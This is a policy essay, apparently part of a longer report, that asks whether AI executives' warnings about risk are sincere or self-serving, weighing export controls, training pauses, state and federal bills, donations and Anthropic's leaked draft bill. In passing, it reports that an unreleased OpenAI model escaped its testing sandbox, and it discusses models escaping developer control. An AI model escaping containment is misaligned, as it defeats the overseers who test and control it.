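Amodei did not sign the 2023 call for a pause. Anthropic released its first Claude model that same month and was well behind OpenAI, so a freeze would have given it time to catch up. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave this explanation three years later, when he needed to explain why he now wanted to slow down,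 so it may be tidier than his thinking at the time. Even so, self-interest does not explain why he didn't sign in 2023.

### Selling chips to China

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls amount to a slowdown for Chinese developers. Nvidia loses customers, while Anthropic likely gains because it competes with those developers and buys large quantities of chips itself.

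In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones at what seemed a very low cost, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei wrote in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the controls had become "even more existentially important" (quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk). He explained why a couple of months later at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that the cost of building a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, but developers' spending rises about tenfold because better models are worth more. At any point in this process, a developer with more chips gets a better model.

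Amodei's figures, multiplied together, imply that a developer whose budget keeps up with the field gets about 40 times as much from its spending each year, while one whose budget stays flat gets only four times as much. If controls limit Chinese developers' chip supply, those developers can keep improving quickly and still fall further behind. This argument depends on the controls working, and Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek had some smuggled chips.

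In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent and that Chinese companies had responded by developing their own chips. He wanted developers around the world, including those in China, to build on American hardware. Nvidia's sales in China had been about $17 billion in its previous financial year, or 13 percent of its revenue, and a new restriction that spring forced it to write off $4.5 billion.

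Amodei's and Huang's positions suit their companies, but they also follow from what each man says about danger. Someone who thinks powerful AI could be catastrophic has a reason to keep it from a rival government, while someone who thinks it is an ordinary tool has a reason to sell it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which it estimated would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars. That November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Criticizing an investor's business in those terms suggests some conviction. Huang's arguments have cost Nvidia nothing comparable. Still, a lasting advantage over Chinese rivals would be worth far more to Anthropic than the sales it gave up.

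Neither man had changed his position by late 2026, although U.S. policy had moved toward Huang's. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed chip export controls among the policies Anthropic had pressed for. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticized the essay for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies separated from autocracies. In November Amodei still supported "holding the line on export controls", though he also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety (Amodei).

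Huang resigned on November 12, after a two-week scandal, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, temporarily took over (Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). The technology analyst Patience said a Justice Department investigation that raised questions about Nvidia's compliance with export rules in Southeast Asia was still open. The resignation creates a test of whether Nvidia's business or Huang's own beliefs explain what he said about AI risk. His successor should say much the same if the business explains it, but the company's message may change if his beliefs do. The test is imperfect because the board is unlikely to choose anyone who wants the world to buy fewer chips.

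### The calls of September 2026

OpenAI slowed down more than three weeks before Amodei called on the whole industry to do so. On August 18, it announced that it had paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI then resumed some work but kept its largest planned run on hold.

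Liu (2026) discusses OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training alongside the company's finances in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's revenue had passed $11.5 billion. Some people online suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Liu points out that outsiders could not tell whether this was true. However, Altman said that the pause would delay later releases, a disadvantage for a company whose investors already thought it was growing too slowly.

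Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Hubinger agreed with him and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

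Coxon was more critical of OpenAI's understanding of the danger than of Anthropic's, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026). He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because it took safety more seriously, but found that it could not leave the race either. He wanted the leading American laboratories to agree on a pace and, if necessary, temporarily stop improving their models. He was leaving the industry, so he had less to gain from this proposal than any executive who spoke that month.

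Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He asked for much less than Coxon had. He wrote that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, but that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Of his three steps, only the first, outside evaluation, bound Anthropic immediately. The second, limits on the rate of progress, would apply to every frontier developer in the democracies. He said a coordinated approach would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

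This is close to what we would expect a leader to request out of self-interest alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to list its shares, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, but he did not accuse Amodei of pretending to be worried.

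But a leader who wanted only to protect his lead could have asked for the shared limit without inviting outsiders to watch his company first. Amodei proposed giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to the training process, and having them report incidents. Those reports could have embarrassed Anthropic weeks before it sold shares.

The United Nations took up the subject later that month, and Altman attended a Security Council meeting on AI on September 23. In essays, posts and speeches to the UN, he and Amodei described alarming scenarios and asked for regulation and independent testing, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Two days after the Security Council meeting, OpenAI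 paused again, this time halting training and testing of its newest generation of models. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running (Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026)).

The analysts and former officials who spoke to the Associated Press thought Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to look like cautious market leaders at a time when they needed capital. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, suggested that talk of human extinction benefits companies regardless of which one is ahead, because it moves attention away from present harms such as the use of AI in war. The companies replied that Anthropic had asked for regulation for years and that OpenAI had paused its training.

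Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". They had interests of their own, since AI was driving much of the country's economic growth and Trump had made deals that tied the economy more closely to technology companies.

The table shows what each company stood to gain or lose. Google's and Microsoft's entries are the hardest to fill in. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but he speaks for Google's laboratory more than for its advertising business. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) names Microsoft alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as raising alarms.

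| Company | Position in September 2026 | What its leaders wanted | Stake in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ahead in revenue; about to list | Outside evaluators, then shared limits on pace | Could keep its lead and look careful to investors, or frighten them |
| OpenAI | Behind Anthropic in revenue; reportedly preparing to list | A joint pause; independent auditors | Time to catch up and a chance to spend less; delays if it paused alone |
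| SpaceX with xAI | Behind in models; already listed | Musk backed Amodei | Gains from a freeze, loses from a shared speed limit |
| Google | Near the front; part-owner of Anthropic | Hassabis backed the direction | Some gain through its stake in Anthropic, whoever leads |
| Microsoft | Sells its own and other companies' models | Attention to safety | Unclear |
| Meta | Behind in models | Each company to look after its own safety | A shared speed limit would hold it in place |
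| Nvidia | Dominant in chips | No slowdown | Lost sales |

Self-interest correctly predicts Nvidia's position, and probably Anthropic's and OpenAI's too. It works less well for Meta and xAI, which were both behind, because Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown and Musk supported one. It also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's two pauses, since a company in second place should be the least likely to stop on its own. The pauses were short and partial, but no other company in the table had announced anything like them by then. Anthropic came closest. According to Beijing Business Today, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

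On September 29, Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House, where they agreed to a voluntary accord. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang attended, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). The companies accepted independent audits and safeguards against models accessing systems without authorization, and Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

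Zuckerberg spoke there about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Executives who had disagreed in public for weeks could all support the accord because it contained no call to slow down. It included something like Amodei's first step but nothing on his second.

Amodei returned to the second step in November, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares on the 19th. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Such limits would first restrict the company closest to that point, so if that was Anthropic, his proposal would hold back his own company before the others.

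### Cowen's account

The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, offers an explanation in which no one is lying. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, he argues that each man sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won, and that the other two cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. "So when these CEOs plead altruism, you should actually believe them," he writes. In his view, they do worry about safety, but they worry even more that someone else will build very powerful AI first.

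On this view, money matters less than power, broadly defined as the ability to get things done before others can. Cowen thinks the usual story about companies capturing their regulators leaves this out, because the three men mainly want to win in the market. He isn't alarmed by this, and hopes several companies will roughly tie.

Cowen's account explains why someone might plead for caution while building as fast as he can. It also fits Musk, who had already registered a new company when he signed a call for a pause, and Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips from China. Amodei's own description of Anthropic's strategy is only partly compatible with it. He denies that the aim is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic sets an example which competition then pushes rivals to copy. But he concedes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being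 ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader who believed this would want to win for much the reason Cowen gives.

The leaders Cowen describes are very hard to tell apart from leaders who just want to win. He says their selfish and altruistic motives favor the same actions. We could distinguish them only in a case where a rival's victory looked safer than their own. OpenAI's 2018 charter covered such a case by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. No frontier developer is known to have stepped aside for another, and by Cowen's account none ever would, because none trusts a rival enough.

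### Watching the spending

Cowen advises ignoring talk of a pause and looking at spending on computing, which "costs real dollars". He says this spending was continuing apace and even intensifying, but gives no figures. Anthropic's announcements give some idea of the scale. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The following month it announced $50 billion of data centers in the United States and committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In August 2026, a headline on Yicai's site reported another agreement, worth $10 billion, with a cloud computing start-up. These sums may overlap, so we can't add them up, but each of the first three exceeds the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

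So Cowen is right about the direction of spending. But all four commitments came before Amodei's September essay, so they cannot show whether he meant it. Companies sign these contracts years ahead, so their spending that autumn mostly reflects earlier decisions. The contracts Anthropic signs in the year after the essay would be a better test.

Total spending also combines different uses of computing. Anthropic was growing so fast that it needed far more computing just to serve its customers. Safety work needs computing too, and Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. A company could therefore slow its most dangerous research and still buy more chips every quarter. The amount spent on training larger models would be more informative, but companies rarely publish it. Outsiders rarely see decisions about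 such training, but they did when OpenAI left its largest planned training run on hold.

Spending on larger models would not prove that a leader was insincere, because one company may be unable to slow the field by itself. A leader who sincerely fears AI would most like everyone to slow down, but if the others won't, he may think it better to race than to leave the technology to people who worry less. A leader who cares only about winning would also race and would sign the same contracts, so we can't use the contracts to tell the two apart. Once a binding agreement is on offer, the sincere leader should accept limits on his own company, while the other should find reasons to delay.

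This defense is strong for a company in second or third place but weaker for the leader, which can slow down somewhat without falling behind. In the example with a six-month lead, the leader could work at half speed for a year before the follower caught up. Anthropic's own safety policy reflects this difference. In 2023 the company promised to pause if the risks grew too high, but Huxiu reports that since February 2026 the policy has called for a delay only if Anthropic is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. In September Amodei described a risk of catastrophe, while his critics described Anthropic as being in the lead. He committed Anthropic to evaluators that month, and in November he announced what he called first steps toward following his proposed rules voluntarily. Outsiders could not determine whether Anthropic's lead was large enough for its policy to require more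 than that.

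## Laws under debate and what leaders say about them

A company leader who asks for regulation commits to very little until someone drafts a law that specifies who must do what. Leaders' positions on particular bills are therefore better evidence than their general warnings. These positions also let us check the accusation of regulatory capture against real laws.

### How a law can help the companies it covers

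Regulatory capture has a long history outside AI. *In Defense of the Revolving Door* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which handed some of its safety certification duties to aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing. Wang notes that the word "capture" is itself an accusation, since it implies that an industry's wishes are not a legitimate basis for policy.

*Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, a post on the Independent Institute's blog, illustrates the economist George Stigler's classic explanation of why capture happens with a rule that costs each of a million customers $5 and gives the money to one company. No customer will spend a day fighting over $5, but the company will pay lobbyists to keep the $5 million. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites a real case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline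 business and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

A law can also help a company by raising its rivals' costs, even if the regulator doesn't favor that company. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in testing and paperwork. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. If the smaller company leaves the market and the larger one picks up half its sales at a 50 percent profit margin, the larger company gains $25 million, which is $5 million more than the law costs it.

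The remaining $5 million depends on the law passing. If the chance of that is one in five, the plan is worth $1 million on average. That is the profit on $2 million of sales, which is only 0.01 percent of the larger company's revenue. If the company's talk of danger drives away more than $2 million in sales, the plan loses money.

On the same assumptions, removing a rival with $5 billion in revenue would bring a much larger average gain, about $246 million, which is enough to make up for losing 2.5 percent of sales. But a $20 million cost would not remove such a rival, because that is only 0.4 percent of its revenue. Fixed costs mainly hurt small companies, and removing those gains little unless there are many of them or one is about to grow. To hurt a large competitor, a law has to do something stronger, such as banning open weights or letting an agency refuse a license.

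The capture explanation therefore holds only if the company asks for a law that burdens its rivals more than itself and has a real chance of passing. The law must also help the company more than the alarm hurts its business.

### Altman in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". He suggested a new agency, quite similar to the Civil Aeronautics Board, that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted independent audits, and said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects. OpenAI led the field at the time, so a licensing agency could have protected it from competitors trying to catch up.

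In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Billy Perrigo of Time described a paper he had obtained, which OpenAI sent to European Union officials in September 2022 while they were drafting the EU AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a category subject to strict duties. The European Parliament's later text did not classify such models as high-risk and gave them a shorter list of obligations. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

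Altman's support for licensing dangerous future models is compatible with OpenAI's lobbying for light rules on GPT-3, which was not dangerous. The lobbying paper also came eight months before his Senate testimony, so it was not a retreat from what he said there. Still, OpenAI resisted rules that might soon have applied to it, while the strict rules Altman favored would have applied only later.

Altman no longer wanted strict rules when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States required government approval before a model's release, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He asked for one "light touch" federal framework and said he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

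The capture explanation does not fit this change well. OpenAI had far more revenue to protect in 2025 than in 2023, so a license that kept competitors out should have become more attractive. Simple self-interest fits better, because companies usually dislike rules that would delay their products. The audience may also have mattered, since a Democrat who wanted to regulate AI chaired the 2023 hearing and Cruz, who did not, chaired the 2025 one. But audience cannot explain why Altman again sought more oversight in September 2026, from a government whose president opposed it.

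### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first American bill to put serious legal duties on frontier developers. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them if a model contributed to a disaster.

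OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules belonged in federal law. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

In July Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it, and asked him to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. In August Amodei wrote that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. The amendments reduced exposure to lawsuits for Anthropic and all its competitors, which is evidence that Anthropic was not trying to burden its rivals. Musk backed the bill more clearly, even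 though it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, even though critics of the bill often said it would benefit the largest AI companies.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so the bill required little change from the company. Amodei later said he preferred disclosure rules at that stage because nobody yet knew how the risks would appear, so stricter rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. It wrote to Newsom asking that California accept compliance with European or federal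 arrangements in place of the state's own rules.

Meanwhile, the companies disagreed about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

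The table compares these positions with what each company's leaders said about risk in general. The European column covers the Act and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Company | General statement | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI could "go quite wrong" (Altman, 2023) | Lobbied for lighter duties; signed the code | Opposed | Asked for other regimes to count instead | Asked for relief from state laws |
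| Anthropic | AI could threaten humanity in extreme cases (Amodei, 2026) | Signed the code | Mild support after amendments | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban; drafted a narrower override in 2026 |
| Google | Extinction risk is a global priority (Hassabis, 2023) | Signed the code, with complaints | Opposed | Did not endorse | Lobbied for the ban |
| Meta | Existential risk not close (Zuckerberg, 2024) | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law | Lobbied for the ban |
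| xAI | Some chance that AI kills everyone (Musk, 2023) | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Musk in favor | No prominent position | No prominent position |
| Nvidia | Extinction talk is "complete nonsense" (Huang, 2026) | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position | Huang said state-by-state rules would halt the industry |

A company's position on these laws is easy to predict when its leaders play down the risk, and much harder when they warn about it. Meta and Nvidia play down the danger and have generally resisted new rules. Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but a year later two of the three companies opposed the first bill that would have made them legally responsible for a catastrophe.

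Regulatory exposure predicts leaders' positions somewhat better, since SB 1047 would have cost OpenAI, Google and Meta money and all three opposed it. But Anthropic and xAI supported the bill even though it would have cost them money too. Their support is the strongest evidence in the table that a leader's beliefs sometimes matter more than his company's costs. The evidence is weaker for Musk, because xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on.

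### Whether the laws spared small developers

The main bills set size thresholds, whereas companies that wanted laws to crush start-ups should have favored rules that apply to everyone. SB 1047 covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. A company that adapted someone else's model was covered only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. SB 53 uses the same number of operations and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the $20 million in the earlier example would be 4 percent of revenue, and publishing a safety plan probably costs far less.

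A new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would have come under SB 1047 as soon as it trained a large enough model, but the main duties of SB 53 do not apply until the laboratory has substantial revenue. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed without reservation, is therefore more lenient than SB 1047 toward the start-ups most likely to threaten Anthropic.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. It therefore covers more companies, probably including Mistral. A fixed threshold also covers smaller companies over time, as computing gets cheaper.

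SB 1047 could still have hurt small companies indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models from larger developers, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage it from releasing such models. Fewer releases would have hurt start-ups and possibly helped companies selling closed models. This is the best argument that the bill would have raised rivals' costs, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which sold closed models, opposed the bill.

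### Money in elections

Donations are harder to dismiss than testimony because they cost money. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. It collected $125 million that year, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law similar to SB 53. Meta set up its own committees and planned to spend about $65 million on state races in 2026.

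In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on model testing and job losses.

Brockman gave the money as an individual, so his donations don't establish what OpenAI wants. But he had not renounced OpenAI's warnings, and his donations went to stop the kind of laws those warnings might justify. An executive who hoped to use public fear to obtain regulation would be unlikely to pay to defeat the people writing it. Anthropic's donation fits what its leaders say about risk, but a company seeking a law to protect its own business would spend its money the same way. To tell which motive is more likely, we need to look at the text of the law Anthropic wanted.

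### The argument over capture in September 2026

When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more oversight in September 2026, several commentators accused them of wanting to write the rules themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that large companies had no need to capture these regulations because they had originated them, and called the result "regulatory robbery".

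The economist Alex Tabarrok took the other side in *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like* (2026), and Cowen agreed with him that the standard model of capture does not apply. Carney also rejects the word, but he is just as suspicious of the companies. There was no federal AI regulator to capture. And unlike the scattered customers in Stigler's model, opponents of regulation such as Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had as much at stake as the companies asking for laws.

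Federal legislation was also unlikely to pass. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes a president who dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", a House speaker who largely deferred to him, and a Congress in which even narrow attempts at regulation had failed. Senator Rick Scott listed things that Congress had failed to do and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" A company that frightened its customers that month for the sake of a federal license would have risked losing them for something it was unlikely to get.

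In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of citing catastrophic risk to escape laws they already face. Their requests, she says, include a regulator that handles only AI, preemption of state laws, and permission to coordinate in ways that antitrust law forbids. She attributes some of this to habit, because American internet companies have had broad legal immunity for 30 years, and some to ignorance of how law prevents disasters. But she also says that immunity from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars, and that companies find new regulators easier to control than old ones.

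Teachout would rather strengthen ordinary liability and let many parties enforce it, including state attorneys general and private citizens, so that a company cannot escape by winning over one federal agency. This is a good argument against preemption. She is less convincing when she treats the companies as a single group. Amodei fought the ten-year ban on state laws that she counts among the industry's demands. She also predicted that investors would refuse to fund a company that disclosed a risk of destroying civilization, but two months later Anthropic briefly mentioned existential risk in its prospectus and raised a record sum.

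Teachout's concern is close to that of people who work on AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about what capture would look like in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Asked how companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are opinions from a small group and do not measure how often companies succeed. But they suggest that the popular account, in which companies want heavy rules to keep out competitors, is wrong about the form capture is likely to take.

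In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue that companies can get weak rules by using safety work itself, such as model evaluations and alignment techniques, to draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A lawmaker who sees a company testing its own models may conclude that a law is unnecessary. The voluntary accord at the White House in September fits this description. Their argument concerns what safety work can do for a company, and a researcher may do that work sincerely even if a lobbyist uses it this way.

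The most confident defense of the companies is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander calls the capture story clearly false, partly because people with nothing to gain are equally worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or higher. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the concern. It does not show how they act on it, since a company can share this fear and still ask for a law that benefits itself.

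### Anthropic's draft bill

Alexander published his essay on October 15, 2026. The next day Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. These thresholds mirror California's AI laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are based on the size of the disaster rather than the size of the developer, so they apply equally to start-ups and larger companies.

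Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators, and both would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not child-safety laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found Anthropic's version much weaker. It set no standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

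In its draft, Anthropic also asked for less than its chief executive had in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and said the government should be able to keep unsafe models off the market.

| | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
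| Who can block a model | The government, in light of outside assessments | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it and proves the case |
| Weight of expert views | They inform the government's decision | The court decides without deference to the department or the evaluators |
| Standards | Evaluators apply set standards | The Commerce Department may never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
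| Guard against abuse | Measures to prevent political favoritism and arbitrary decisions | The court must weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make frontier models harder to restrict than under existing law.

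In September Amodei publicly described a danger that might arrive within 6 to 12 months and grow from there, which a judge could easily find too distant to meet the test of imminence. Hashim adds that with state laws overridden and no power to set new standards, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI systems might be able to build their own successors within a year, which is faster than Congress usually passes laws.

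Anthropic had reason to fear a government with broad powers. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company singled out by a capricious administration, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against a vindictive official, but that fear does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

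Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon said that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He described the draft as a translation of the June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out things Anthropic wanted, including the ideas in Amodei's September essay, which were too new. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation.

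The draft looks more like the weak regulation that Wei's experts feared than an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Its cheap audits and high bar for blocking models would help OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic, though Hashim credits it with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. The timing also supports this reading, because stronger state laws were coming and a federal law that overrode them had become more valuable to every frontier developer. In this case, the company's regulatory exposure predicted the law it drafted better than its leader's statements about risk did.

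### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, has for years made the same charge as Sarah Shoker, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It argues that speculation about a future superintelligence lets companies pose as responsible while discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power in those companies get less scrutiny. The charge could be true even if nobody is lying, because a sincere warning could also distract people.

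The claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms assumes that attention is limited, so that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this assumption in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

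These results are strong evidence against the accusation when it is made about the public. They are weaker evidence about lawmakers, who can hold only a limited number of hearings and pass only a few bills. Reading a headline in a survey is also likely to affect people less than years of speeches by chief executives, and 15 of Wei's 17 experts thought that companies influence what policymakers discuss.

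California offers some evidence that legislators can address catastrophic risk and present harms in the same session. In the autumn of 2025, within about two weeks of signing SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, Newsom also signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and for users who talk about suicide.

The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have shielded companies from much scrutiny of present harms, because it would have blocked many state rules on discrimination and deepfakes as well as catastrophe. Meta, whose leader plays down the risk of extinction, lobbied for the ban, while Amodei, who warns of that risk, argued against the ban.

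## The same people before and after they ran AI companies

Comparing what one person said in different jobs keeps temperament and training much the same, which a comparison between Amodei and Zuckerberg cannot do. If Musk's message about risk had changed between 2014, when he sold cars and rockets, and 2024, when he also sold a chatbot, we would have better reason to suspect that his business influenced what he said.

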